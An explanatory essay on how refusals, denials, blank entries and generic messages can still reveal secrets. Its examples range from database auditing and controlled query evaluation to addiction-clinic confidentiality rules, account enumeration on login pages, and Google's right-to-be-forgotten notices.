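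A probability limit doesn't prevent leaks if the auditor checks it only for the true value. The slides *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* consider a rule that rejects a question if the answer would let the asker assign a probability above 0.15 to a person's actual age. If only one age would break the limit, a rejection reveals that age. The slides' solution is to check the limit for every possible age, the same correction the auditor needed for Cy.

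*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another remedy, for a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other questions. Its auditor works out everything that a denial discloses and takes this into account when checking later questions. Suppose a denial has revealed that Ann and Bob either both have a disease or both don't, and someone then asks how many of Ann, Bob and Cy have it. A count of 1 would show that Cy has the disease and the other two don't, but an auditor that ignored the earlier denial might treat that answer as safe. The auditor must also check what a denial would disclose before issuing it, since in the salary example the denial alone causes the harm.

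An operator can also avoid denials altogether by adding random noise to the answers, but then nobody gets an exact figure.

### Refusing or lying

While auditing protects numbers in a table, *controlled query evaluation* protects particular statements, such as "Cy has the disease". It protects them from someone who asks yes-or-no questions and draws logical conclusions from the replies. In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied how a system could keep such secrets by refusing to answer. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti later compared refusing with lying, which here means giving the opposite of the true answer.

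Researchers in this field usually assume that the user is well informed. In a study of systems that can refuse but not lie, Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows the list of potential secrets and the algorithm of the *censor*, the program that decides how to reply. If the secret is that a person has AIDS, it must always seem possible to the user, even with this knowledge, that the person does not have it.

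A censor that only refuses can protect a secret by considering both possible answers. If either "yes" or "no" would reveal the secret, given what the user already knows, the censor refuses to answer, whichever is true, just as an agency gives a Glomar response even when it has no records. This works provided that the user couldn't already deduce the secret, but a system that hides who has a disease must also withhold the harmless "no" about every healthy person.

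A censor that only lies would answer "no" whenever a user asks whether someone is ill. This answer is true for healthy people and false for the rest, so the system gives more correct answers than one that refuses. But a user who knows the rule learns nothing from a "no", because the system gives the same answer about everyone. The correct answers are useful only to people who trust the system, and those people will also believe the false ones.

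Lying doesn't work if both answers are secret. Suppose a union database must not reveal whether Ann voted for or against a strike. If it always lies about her vote, anyone who knows the rule can reverse the reply and get the truth, so the database has to refuse.

Protecting several secrets by lying also requires extra lies. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the disease, and a user asks whether at least one of them does. A truthful "yes" doesn't reveal either diagnosis. But if the user then asks about Ann and the system falsely replies "no", the user will conclude, correctly, that Bob has the disease. A second "no", about Bob, would contradict the first answer. A system that can lie but can't refuse to answer must therefore answer the first question falsely, by saying that neither has the disease. If every patient's diagnosis is secret, a hospital's system would have to deny that any of its patients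 had the disease.

Biskup and Bonatti showed that a censor can combine the two methods. It gives the true answer if that is safe, lies if only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses if both answers would. The table compares the methods when Ann and Bob both have the disease and the user asks the two questions in order.

| Method | "Does Ann or Bob have it?" | "Does Ann have it?" | Main cost |
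|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing only | "Yes" | Refusal | Withholds harmless answers about healthy people |
| Lying only | "No" (false) | "No" (false) | Gives false answers even to questions that were safe |
| Combined | "Yes" | Refusal | Some users get refusals and others get false answers |

After the truthful "yes", a "yes" about Ann would reveal her diagnosis and a "no" would reveal Bob's, so the combined censor refuses. Its refusal is safe because it would have refused whichever answer was true. If the user had asked only about Ann, it would have replied with a false "no". Biskup and Bonatti proved that the combined method keeps the secrets and can be more cooperative than either refusing or lying alone.

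False answers are therefore necessary only when refusing is unacceptable for some other reason. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) mentions a government employee who is secretly a spy. If a staff directory gives everyone else's job but refuses to give this person's, the refusal is suspicious. The government could enter a false job for the spy, or make the directory refuse for all staff, which would make it useless. The logic doesn't settle the moral question of whether an AI system may lie to protect someone.

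Many databases are also incomplete, so "unknown" can be a truthful reply. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) covers refusing, lying and the combined method for this case. A refusing censor has to consider three possible replies, "yes", "no" and "unknown". If it replied "unknown" for people with no test result and refused for everybody else, its refusals would show who had taken the test. A lying censor can also give a false "unknown", which may be easier to maintain than a false "no" because it rules nothing out.

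Recent work tries to reduce the number of false or missing answers. Bonatti and colleagues designed a system with the "longest honeymoon" property, meaning that it answers truthfully for as long as it can before it deceives the user. Suppose nobody may learn that Ann both complained about her manager and took sick leave. The system reveals whichever fact a user asks about first and hides the other. The researchers argue that people probably ask their most important questions first. Two users could learn both facts by comparing answers, but the researchers note that a system can treat several users as one, with a shared history of questions.

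These methods are easy to get slightly wrong. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) studies a cautious approach that gives an answer only if every optimal censor would give it. It preserves confidentiality for questions that ask whether several things are all true, but not for questions that join alternatives with "or", like the one about Ann or Bob. A stricter version protects the secrets in both cases but withholds more.

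### Full deniability and its cost

Many organisations protect data by leaving certain entries blank for certain users. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bobby, a faculty member at a university in California who hides his hourly pay. The database follows a rule that people with the same role in the same state earn the same. Carrie is also on the faculty in California, and her entry shows $200 an hour, so anyone who sees it and knows the rule can work out Bobby's pay.

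Earlier systems counted a disclosure as a breach only if it gave the exact value. Pappachan and colleagues use a stricter standard called *full deniability*, under which the user must not be able to rule out even one possible value. Let $V$ be the table that the user sees, $V_0$ the same table with every entry blank, and $I(c \mid V)$ the set of values that a sensitive entry $c$ could still have, given the table and the rules. Full deniability requires that, for every sensitive entry,

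$$I(c \mid V) = I(c \mid V_0).$$

The researchers' program does this by hiding more entries. It might hide Bobby's state, so that the user no longer knows whether the rule about pay applies to him and Carrie. But under another rule, a zip code determines the state, and Danny, who has the same zip code as Bobby, is listed under "CA". So the program must also hide one of the entries that would let the user recover Bobby's state, then check whether that entry can itself be recovered, and continue until no hidden entry can be. At each step it picks the entry that, once hidden, blocks the most ways of recovering the others.

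The researchers tested the program on an artificial set of tax records for 10,000 people, with between 10 and 100 sensitive entries. The number of entries it hid rose roughly in proportion to the number of sensitive ones. A version that chose the entries at random had to hide 5.3 times as many.

Tolerating some leakage did surprisingly little to reduce the number of entries the program hid. When the researchers let the user rule out half the possible values of a sensitive entry, the program hid almost as many entries as before. Even when the user could rule out nine-tenths of the values, it hid only about 15% fewer. On real hospital records, the reduction was marginal. An operator who accepts a weaker guarantee may therefore get few extra answers.

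The researchers also attacked the tax records with HoloClean, a program that repairs damaged data by predicting missing values. When they hid only the sensitive entries, which were people's home states, HoloClean recovered all of them. After the researchers' own program had hidden the additional entries, HoloClean recovered 14 of 90, or about 16%. Guesses based on how common each state was were right 3% to 10% of the time. HoloClean's small remaining advantage probably comes from looser patterns in the data, which the researchers' program is designed to ignore. Almost everything in a database is slightly correlated with everything else, so accounting for those patterns would require hiding far too much.

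For comparison, Pappachan and colleagues cite a method that protects sensitive records by releasing only a random selection of the others. It withholds about 91% of the non-sensitive data at a strict privacy setting and about 37% at a looser one. It does not need a list of the rules that connect the entries, but offers only a probabilistic guarantee.

Full deniability has a weakness like the one Kenthapadi and colleagues described, because a blank entry is a kind of denial and can itself reveal information. Suppose Bobby's state is sensitive and the program hides Danny's zip code to protect it. The program does this only because the two zip codes match. A user who knew why Danny's zip code was missing could conclude that Bobby lives in the same state as Danny, whose state is still visible. The researchers therefore assume that users don't know which entries are sensitive, whereas Bonatti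 and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and which secrets are to be protected. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also consider relaxing their assumptions in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, an extended version of the work.

One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how many more entries a safer rule might hide and how much slower it might be. They ran a version of the program that treats every rule as a possible route to a sensitive entry, without checking whether the values in the table make it one. This version would protect Bobby's state in the same way whether or not Danny had the same zip code. It hid 1.4 times as many entries as their own program, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of sensitive entries. The researchers included it to test the efficiency of their own program, and did not test this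 version against a user who knows which entries are sensitive.

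## Clinics and login pages that must hide who is registered

Anyone who looked at the university database could see that Bobby worked there, and only his pay was secret. For a patient at an addiction clinic or a member of a dating site for married people, the secret is that they are on the list at all. So the clinic or site has to give the same reply about someone whether or not they are on its list.

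### Asking an addiction clinic about someone

Addiction treatment programmes that receive US government support follow federal privacy rules called Part 2. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the existence of a record should not leave a patient more vulnerable than someone with the same disorder who never sought help. *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017), a revision of the rules by SAMHSA, the federal agency for addiction and mental health services, lists arrest and the loss of a job, a home or custody of children among the risks patients face if others find out.

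Under section 2.13(c) of the eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, staff at a facility that the public knows only as a place for addiction treatment may acknowledge a named patient's presence only with the patient's written consent or a court order. Anyone who hears that a person is staying at such a facility knows why. A general hospital may say that the same person is there, as long as it doesn't reveal the addiction, because the person could be there for another reason, such as a broken leg.

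The section then covers how staff may word a refusal. They may offer the caller a copy of the regulations and explain that these restrict the disclosure of addiction patients' records. They may not say that the regulations restrict a particular patient's records, since that would confirm that the clinic has records for that patient. Suppose a man calls an addiction clinic to ask whether his employee Daniel Reed is a patient there. The table shows how these rules apply to three possible replies.

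| Reply | Under the current section 2.13(c) | What the caller can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Federal rules prevent us from releasing Daniel Reed's records." | Forbidden | Reed is or was a patient |
| "Federal rules restrict the disclosure of addiction patients' records. I can send you a copy." | Allowed | Nothing about Reed, if staff say this to every caller |
| "Daniel Reed isn't a patient here." | Not expressly forbidden, if true | Reed isn't a patient, but the next person the clinic won't discuss probably is |

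A clinic that gives the third reply makes the same mistake as an agency that gives a Glomar response only when records exist, even though that reply seems the kindest because it clears Reed with his employer.

*Confidentiality of Alcohol and Drug Abuse Patient Records* (1975), an earlier version of the rule from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, treated a statement that someone was not a patient as no less a disclosure than a statement that someone was, and required a "noncommittal response" to improper requests. Clinics could not say that a fictitious person was not a patient, either. Otherwise, a caller could ask about an invented name to learn how the clinic answers when it has no record, and then ask about Reed. The current section has no such ban and prohibits only answers that "affirmatively reveal" treatment, so a clinic could follow its wording and still expose patients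 by telling callers whenever someone is not a patient.

A refusal can still reveal that someone is an addiction patient if it cites the addiction regulations. In 1975 the department dropped a suggestion that staff cite them when they decline to answer. Commenters on the draft had pointed out that some institutions hold both addiction records and ordinary ones, so citing the regulations would show which kind the caller had asked about. The current rule does allow staff to cite them. To avoid identifying addiction patients, a general hospital would have to cite them when refusing questions about any patient, including one with a broken leg, or use a refusal that doesn't mention addiction.

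Part 2 is stricter than freedom of information law about facts that are already public. Its restrictions apply even if the caller already knows the answer, is a police officer or has a subpoena. Tom DeLay's announcement ended the FBI's right to give a Glomar response about its investigation of him, but if an actor discusses her rehab on television, the clinic still needs her written consent or a court order to discuss it.

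Families bear much of the burden. The California Hospital Association's *Notice to Patient Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* includes an exception to confidentiality for medical staff in an emergency, but none for worried relatives. If a mother phones the local clinics looking for her son, the clinic where he is staying has to give her the same reply as the others unless he has signed a consent form.

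### Hospital directories

Most people in a general hospital want visitors to find them. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, therefore lets hospitals keep a directory of patients. *Facility Directories*, a set of answers from the US health department (HHS), explains that the directory may contain a patient's name, location, religious affiliation and condition in general terms. The hospital must first tell patients about the directory and give them a chance to restrict what it contains or opt out.

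EvergreenHealth's *Patient Directory*, a page for the health system's patients, describes what happens when they opt out of the directory. Staff tell callers and visitors that the person is not a patient, and they return flowers to the sender. Patients who want visitors must give out their room numbers themselves.

This is the lying method from controlled query evaluation, applied at a reception desk. EvergreenHealth also keeps the patient's name out of the information system, so a receptionist who checks it may not know that the denial is false. Other hospitals use an alias or flag the record, according to Relias Media's *Defining ‘opt-out’ policies for HIPAA privacy rule*. A flag seems riskier, because the receptionist can see that the patient is in the hospital and has to remember to deny it.

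A denial won't convince a man who watched an ambulance take his wife to the only hospital in town. Regulators considered a similar danger for patients who are unconscious and can't choose for themselves. They advised hospitals to consider whether confirming an abused patient's presence could lead the attacker back to her, and whether a patient's location in the building would imply what was wrong. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's compilation of the rules and commentary, includes this advice.

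Hospitals can protect patients who don't think to ask for secrecy by hiding a whole unit. NYU Langone Health's *Use and Disclosure of PHI in the Patient Directory* leaves patients in certain units out of the directory unless they opt in. But a sister who calls before a patient has opted in will learn no more than an attacker would.

### Ashley Madison's password page

Websites have the same problem. *Account enumeration* means finding out which email addresses, phone numbers or usernames have accounts on a service, usually by entering them into one of its forms. It is a kind of membership inference that needs no access to the service's data.

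The best-known case is Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In July 2015 attackers stole its data and threatened to publish everything unless the site closed. A month later they released a database with more than 30 million email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Ashley Madison Data Breach*. Even before the breach, a suspicious spouse could find out whether an address had an account by entering it on the site's "forgot password" page.

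In *Your affairs were never discreet*, Troy Hunt described the flaw soon after news of the breach. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether a breach exposed their details. He first entered an address with no account, and the page replied that if the address was in the database, an email would arrive shortly. He then created a test account and entered its address. The page gave the same message, so the developers had evidently tried to hide who was a member. But for the registered address, the page had also removed the text box and the send button.

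Fortune (2015) reported the flaw the same day and called reset forms "a common Achilles heel in web security". Anyone could exploit the flaw by entering an address and checking whether the box was still there.

A registered address didn't prove that its owner had joined, either. Hunt later explained to people who found themselves in the stolen data that anyone could have created an account with their address. The page could expose a real member or cast suspicion on someone who had never visited the site.

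Hunt had to avoid making the same disclosure when he added the stolen addresses to Have I Been Pwned. The site classed the breach as sensitive and kept it out of public searches. To check an address, a person has to open a link sent to it. Hunt also refused to look up people's partners for them.

### One message for everyone

The standard remedy, which Ashley Madison almost managed, is to give the same generic reply whether or not the account exists. OWASP, a group that publishes advice on web security, recommends this in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet*. It advises against both "This email address doesn't exist in our database" and "We just sent you a password reset link", because each is true in only one case. After a failed login, the site should say that the user ID or password is invalid, without saying which. When someone signs up, it should say that it has emailed an activation link,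 even if the address already has an account.

A website has an advantage over the addiction clinic because it can show everyone the same message on the page and email the real answer to the address entered. The owner of the address can still reset the password, but a stranger who enters it doesn't find out whether it is registered.

Hiding whether an address is registered makes password resets harder for users. Someone with three email addresses who can't remember which one they used will see the same message three times and then have to search three inboxes. If nothing arrives, they may have picked the wrong address, or the email may be in a spam folder. In *Different password reset for wrong username/email*, a discussion on the Discourse software forum, Hawthorne said that less technical users would tell the administrator that the site was broken. OWASP accepts that some people will give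 up on a confusing site, and lets developers weigh this against how sensitive the site's data is.

*Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services* (Eesmaa, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, recommends reducing this problem by sending an email to every address that anyone enters. If the address has no account, the email says so and offers a link to register, so the person with three addresses gets a clear answer in each inbox. Because an email arrives whether or not there is an account, someone sitting near the target can't find out by entering the address and listening for a notification on the target's phone.

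The drawback is that strangers can make the site email people who have never used it. An unexpected email from an online furniture shop is a small nuisance, but one from Ashley Madison in a couple's shared inbox could start an argument even if it says that no account exists.

Identical messages can't always hide who is registered. If users choose their own usernames, the registration page has to tell them when a name is taken. Messaging apps also need to show people which of their contacts they can reach. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), a study that enumerated three billion accounts, describes an earlier test in which researchers tried ten million American phone numbers and found 21,095 WhatsApp accounts in two and a half hours.

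OWASP suggests that sites that can't use a generic message add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. CAPTCHAs and limits on repeated attempts make it harder to collect millions of addresses, but they do little to stop a jealous partner from checking just one.

### Timing, layout and half-finished repairs

A login page can show the same error for every failed login and still reveal who is registered by how long the error takes to appear. In OWASP's example, a login program looks up the username and returns an error at once if it doesn't exist. If it does exist, the program first converts the password into a scrambled form called a hash and checks it against the stored one, so the same error arrives later. To fix this, the program can compute the hash every time, even for usernames that don't exist.

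A page can also respond faster when an account exists. In *Password reset endpoint leaks account existence via timing side-channel*, a post on the forum of the login service Auth0, a customer described the results of a security test. The reset page gave the same message for every address, but took about 130 to 260 milliseconds when the account existed and 260 to 370 when it didn't. An asker can exploit this gap without knowing its cause by timing the page with their own registered address and an invented one, then checking which time is closer to that for the target's address.

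Eesmaa's solution is to have the server reply before it looks up the address, much as an agency can give a Glomar response without searching its files.

Maceiras, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2024) found in *Know their Customers* that 93.7% of 63 popular services were vulnerable to account enumeration. Eesmaa tested 55 Estonian services by entering an address with an account and one without, then comparing the responses. All 55, including a mental health site, several dating sites and school portals used by children, revealed somewhere whether an address had an account.

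Registration forms leaked most often, on all 50 services that had one. Password reset forms leaked on 33 of 50. Many registration forms also let the asker check without alerting the target. The asker enters the target's address and two passwords that don't match. If the server checks the address first, it reports that the address is taken. The mismatched passwords make the form fail either way, so the target never gets an email.

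Some differences were invisible on the screen. One site changed the title of the page, and another returned slightly different code to the browser. Eesmaa also measured differences in response time of at least half a second on 29 of 167 website forms and processes, including one of about ten seconds. Each test ran only once, so ordinary network delays may explain some of these differences.

After Eesmaa reported the flaws, 5 services fixed them completely and 21 fixed them only in part. City24, a property site, adopted a neutral message saying that an email would go to the address if it had an account, but showed it only when there was no account. Registered addresses still got a message saying that the email had gone out. This was the agencies' mistake in reverse, and the replies still revealed who was registered.

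Legal pressure helped somewhat. After the Estonian data protection authority told Eesmaa that companies have to deal with such leaks, Eesmaa sent formal requests under European data protection law to 47 companies that had not fully fixed theirs. Seven more companies then fully fixed their leaks, bringing the total to 15. Twelve of the 47 defended the practice as a legitimate interest, but Eesmaa argues that companies hardly need to reveal their customers to strangers when safer designs exist.

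### Automated receptionists

Clinics are now using software to answer their phones, which brings the two settings together. IBTimes UK's *Architecting Voice AI with Gaurav Kesharwani* (2026) describes voice agents that work with dental practices' records, and their designer's methods for isolating patients' health information. Patients may soon have their own agents too. Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, warned that health systems will have to choose between blocking patients' agents and building their own.

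Official guidance on what a clinic's voice agent should say about other people is hard to find, and so are reports of an agent exposing a patient. But an agent that books appointments will probably ask for a name and date of birth, and a caller can give someone else's. If it offers to move Thursday's appointment for one person and to register another as a new patient, it reveals who is already registered, as the login pages did. A pause while it loads a patient's file could reveal the same thing, even if its words didn't. A caller could also use their own AI agent to try the same name at every addiction clinic in a city, with much less effort than it would take the mother looking for her son.

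A clinic could adapt the remedy for password pages. Its voice agent would tell every caller that if the details match a patient, a text message will go to the number on file. The agent would discuss appointments only with someone who replies from that number. A patient who had changed numbers would not get the text and would have to go to the clinic in person.

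## Google's notice on searches for people's names

In 2014, a European court gave people a right to have links removed from searches for their name. Google then faced much the same problem as the login pages, because telling searchers which lists of results it had changed would reveal who had something to hide.

The case concerned Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Searches for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over social security debts, which he had since paid. In the *Google Spain* judgment of 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the page, which is greater if the person has a role in public life.

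This became known as the right to be forgotten, and people have since made similar requests to AI companies. The name is misleading because the page stays on the publisher's website and still appears in other searches. In an example from Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, an article about John Smith's trip to Paris disappears from searches for "john smith" but not from searches for "trip to paris". By 2020, Google had received almost 900,000 requests covering nearly 3.5 million web addresses and had removed 46% of those addresses, according to its *Submission to the public consultation on Guidelines 5/2019*.

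### From a warning to a blanket notice

Google already told users when it had removed links to pirated material, and it considered doing the same for right-to-be-forgotten removals. European regulators objected, telling Google that a flag would make it clear that some individuals had wanted information about them suppressed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice Without Removal Requests* (2014).

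The danger was greatest for people with unusual names, as the journalist Danny Sullivan explained in Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A Right*. A flag on a search for a rare name would point to one person, while a flag on "Emily White" wouldn't show which of the many Emily Whites had made a request. Anyone who saw the flag could repeat the search on google.com, where Google was not removing anything at the time, and find the missing link.

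When Google began removing links in June 2014, it put the same notice at the bottom of the results for most searches that looked like a person's name: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe." The notice appeared whether or not Google had removed anything, and people soon saw it on searches for friends who had never made a request.

The drawback is that the notice no longer does what Google wanted. Someone looking up a prospective business partner can't tell from it whether the results are complete. Sullivan expected people to start ignoring the notice and wondered whether Google should show it at all.

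### The regulators' test

In November 2014 the national data protection authorities wrote in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment*, usually called WP 225, that no data protection rule required search engines to tell users about removals. They wrote that a search engine could do so only if users "cannot in any case come to the conclusion" that a specific individual had asked for a removal.

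A notice passes this test if it depends only on the name in the search box, since anyone who knew the rule could predict when it would appear. But the Working Party also wanted search engines to use notices consistently so that users would not make wrong assumptions, so it was concerned about insinuations as well as leaks. It thought a notice tied to certain kinds of search term would be difficult to manage. It advised search engines to put a general statement permanently on their pages instead, but Google kept its notice for name searches.

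The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in 2018. It has updated the advice on which links to remove, but not the test for notices to users. Its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) apply the right under the GDPR, the EU's newer data protection law, and still refer search engines to parts of WP 225. *Search engine delisting* (2026), the EDPB's two-page checklist for search engines, doesn't mention notices to users. WP 225 therefore remains the clearest official statement on them.

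Google's privacy FAQ says the company shows the notice for most names. But the page still calls the 2014 judgment "recent", so it is weak evidence of how often people see the notice now.

The legal article *Disclosure, Exposure and the ʻRight to be Forgottenʼ after Google Spain* agrees that telling users about identifiable removals would defeat the right to be forgotten. It argues that search engines should instead help researchers study removals under safeguards. The public would then learn how Google uses its power to remove links, though a searcher still wouldn't know whether a particular list of results was complete.

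### Celebrities and unusual names

Google did not show the notice for celebrities. Sullivan's best guess at the reason was that people would assume the celebrity had asked for a removal. Whether someone is famous is public knowledge, but Google decides who counts as a celebrity, and searchers can't see its list.

Sullivan did find the notice under Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body. Mosley had won court cases in France and Germany to make Google drop pictures of him at an orgy, and his lawyers were considering using the new right too. Google may not have thought he was famous enough for the exception, or its software may have treated his name as a common one. A searcher who knew that celebrities were exempt might reasonably have suspected that Google had removed results about him. Showing the notice under every name would have prevented that suspicion.

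Unusual names could cause a similar problem. Google was building a database of names that would trigger the notice, and Sullivan doubted that it would ever be complete. Suppose it lacks the name Ivo Tarnquist. If Google never shows the notice for names outside the database, a search for Tarnquist reveals nothing, even if he has had links removed. But if Google also shows the notice whenever it has removed something, the notice under his name reveals the removal. Someone could check by searching for his siblings, whose names would bring up no notice.

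Google's statement that it shows the notice for most names, "not just pages that have been affected by a removal", is consistent with either rule. The second rule would expose the people the blanket notice was supposed to protect. The permanent statement that the Working Party recommended would avoid both problems because it would appear on all searches, including those for Mosley, Tarnquist and the weather.

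### Reading the notice as a hint

In May 2015 Chuka Umunna, a British politician, withdrew from the contest to lead the Labour Party. Somebody searched for his name, saw the notice and suggested on Twitter that it must have something to do with his withdrawal. Baines, in *Google's Innuendo*, cited this as an example of readers misunderstanding the notice, and reported that a Twitter search for its wording found a lot of similar speculation.

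Jon Baines, who blogs about information rights, had found the notice under his own name, although as far as he knew Google had removed nothing about him. It also appeared for John Keats, Eleanor Roosevelt and Nigel Molesworth, a fictional schoolboy. This means the notice is no evidence about Umunna, so the tweet was an insinuation.

Google explained its rule only to people who clicked "Learn more". Baines wanted the notice itself to say that results might be missing for any search term, and suspected that Google had chosen the existing wording to undermine the judgment. He complained that the notice processed his personal data unfairly, and Google's British office referred him to its American parent company.

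Two readers of the blog defended Google, pointing out that the notice had to appear under innocent people's names to avoid exposing those who had made requests. One also thought that "may have been removed" was enough of a caveat. Baines replied that he objected to the wording. He was right that Google could easily improve it, but his evidence that people misread the notice comes from tweets, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was.

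### Searching with and without a name

*The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated that even a perfectly worded notice on every page would not hide who had asked for removals. The researchers started with 283 British news pages that Google was known to have delisted, meaning it had removed them from searches for somebody's name. The BBC had published 167 of the web addresses after Google told it about the removals, and the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian had published the rest. Many of the articles were about sexual assault, murder or financial misconduct. The researchers thought Google had probably removed many of them because the person had been acquitted or had a conviction that the law now treats as spent.

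The addresses didn't show who had made the requests, but the articles mentioned only about two names each on average. The researchers searched Google's British site for each name together with the article's title. Suppose an article called "Two arrested over bank fraud" names Carl Dean and Ann Brown, and Dean, who was later acquitted, has asked Google to remove it.

| Search | Is the article in the results? | Is the notice shown? |
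|---|---|---|
| "Two arrested over bank fraud" and "Ann Brown" | Yes | Yes |
| "Two arrested over bank fraud" and "Carl Dean" | No | Yes |

An article can be missing from the results for a name because it ranks low, but that is unlikely when the search includes its exact title. The searcher can therefore conclude that Dean made the request. Xue and colleagues used this method to identify 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 pages. They checked by repeating the searches on google.com, where every page missing from the British site appeared. For the other 180 pages, the requester was probably someone the article didn't name.

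The notice is the same in both rows of the table, so it reveals nothing, but the missing article does. Similarly, Ashley Madison's password page showed members the same message as everyone else, but without the text box. Google can't return the article in both searches without disobeying the judgment, which requires it to hide the article from people who search for Dean. Developers have a similar problem when they make an AI model forget something, because people can notice the gap.

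The researchers then looked for removals that nobody had made public. They searched the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo for 37 words related to crime and investigations, such as "fraude", and collected 85,123 articles. Pairing each article with the names in it gave 259,812 pairs, too many to search for at the rate Google allows. They filtered out names that appeared in more than three articles, names with fewer than three parts and articles unlikely to concern Spanish court cases, which left 6,410 pairs from 4,164 articles. Searches for these pairs uncovered two delisted articles and the people who had apparently asked for the removals.

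Xue and colleagues estimated from these results that an attacker could find 30–40% of the delisted media pages in the European Union and identify who requested their removal. They extrapolated this from the British pages, 36% of which they had matched to a requester. The El Mundo test shows that the method can work on unknown removals, but it can't confirm the percentage, because the researchers didn't know how many of the 4,164 articles Google had delisted. An attacker would need many computers to get around Google's limits on automated searches.

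The estimate doesn't apply to most removals, either. News media accounted for only about 75,000 of the 1.5 million addresses that people had asked Google to remove by May 2016. Facebook had the most delisted links of any site, about 13,000, but they were scattered among the pages of more than 1.65 billion users. An attacker checking one particular person would not have to search all those pages, though.

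Google could hide a delisted article from every search, whatever the search terms. Xue and colleagues thought this was the only effective defence but that many people would see it as strong censorship. If a court acquitted Dean and convicted Brown, people looking for news about Brown or the bank would be unable to find the article through Google too. An attacker who had found the article on the newspaper's site might still notice that Google never listed it and suspect a removal.

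Hiding the article from searches for everyone it names would do less damage. But the anonymity set would usually contain only about two people, and searches for Brown would no longer show the report of her arrest.

Third, Google could hide the article only when someone searches for Dean's name alone. In 2015 a court in Cologne rejected a man's attempt to remove articles from searches that combined his name with the names of two political parties, reasoning that the searcher had already made the connection. If Google applied this rule to titles, the article would appear in both searches in the table's test. An attacker would have to search for the name alone, and an article missing from those results might just rank low. But anyone who typed "Carl Dean fraud" would find the article, so Dean would lose much of the protection he had asked for. Google's current FAQ says that it hides delisted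 pages from searches *containing* the name.

Search results also still differ between countries. Google removes links from its European sites and, for users in the requester's own country, from google.com. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* says the company doesn't apply removals to its services for countries outside the EU, in line with a 2019 court decision. A searcher with contacts abroad can therefore compare two lists of results. In 2016, the delisted page was among the first 20 results on google.com for 44 of the 80 requesters.

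### Telling website owners

Google told the British newspapers and the BBC which of their pages it had removed from searches, but not who had made the request, so they could publish lists of the delisted pages. Google said that these notices let publishers point out mistakes, and that it had restored some links after hearing from them.

Regulators disliked Google's removal notices to publishers because publishers could draw new attention to old stories. *Enforcing your 'right to be forgotten' may get you remembered* (Parloff, 2014) describes what happened after Google told the New York Times about five removals. The newspaper protected the subjects of three private items (two wedding announcements and a death notice) but identified the other two articles. One was a 2002 report on a court case about the sale of unusable web addresses, and the newspaper again named the two people said to control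 the business. When Parloff searched for either of them on Google's British site, the old article was missing but the new one appeared. Readers couldn't tell which of the two had made the request, so one of them may have been publicized because of the other's request.

Publicity of this kind is not inevitable. Xue and colleagues compared interest in their 80 requesters in the two months before and after the British media republished the links. Google had search data for only 22 of them, and interest rose for 10 and fell for 12. Of 44 requesters, mentions on Twitter rose for 20 and fell for 24. A few people who had received almost no attention before got a burst of it, possibly by chance. The British media had published only the addresses, and the researchers thought the effect might have been much stronger if the media had named the requesters.

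WP 225 found no legal basis for routinely telling website owners about removals, though it allowed search engines to contact a publisher before deciding a difficult case. Spain's regulator ordered Google to stop notifying website owners. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Communicating Responsibilities* (2017), the regulator argued that publishers had moved delisted pages to new addresses, listed the removals or written news stories about them. Spain's National Court overturned the order in April 2019.

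Google told the EDPB that its messages contained no personal data, only the address of the page and the fact that it had removed the link under data protection law. But Xue and colleagues had identified 80 people using only the addresses, the articles and some searches.

In March 2020 the Swedish regulator, IMY, fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for failing to remove two results properly and partly for its messages to website owners. *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020) explains that an owner who received a message could move the page to a new address, where it would show up in searches for the person again. Google's request form also warned people that it would tell the website owner, which might have put them off asking.

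Later that year, a Stockholm court upheld the 50 million kronor fine for the messages and cut the other 25 million to 2 million. Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* recounts that the judges could not see how messages sent after a removal would help Google decide whether to make it. This does not convincingly answer Google's point that publishers had helped it correct mistakes. The court's stronger reason was that once Google has accepted a request, the person's interest in privacy generally outweighs Google's interest in telling the site. *Lexology* reported that an appeal court also ordered Google to pay the 50 million kronor. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court declined to hear the case in December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing and compliance*.

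Google now leaves page addresses out of the takedown notices it sends publishers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* quotes a report in the Guardian that the company is applying the Swedish ruling worldwide. Publishers can still ask Google to review a removal, but this is hard without knowing which page it concerns. A newspaper that wanted to know could run the El Mundo test on its own archive, without having to download the articles first.

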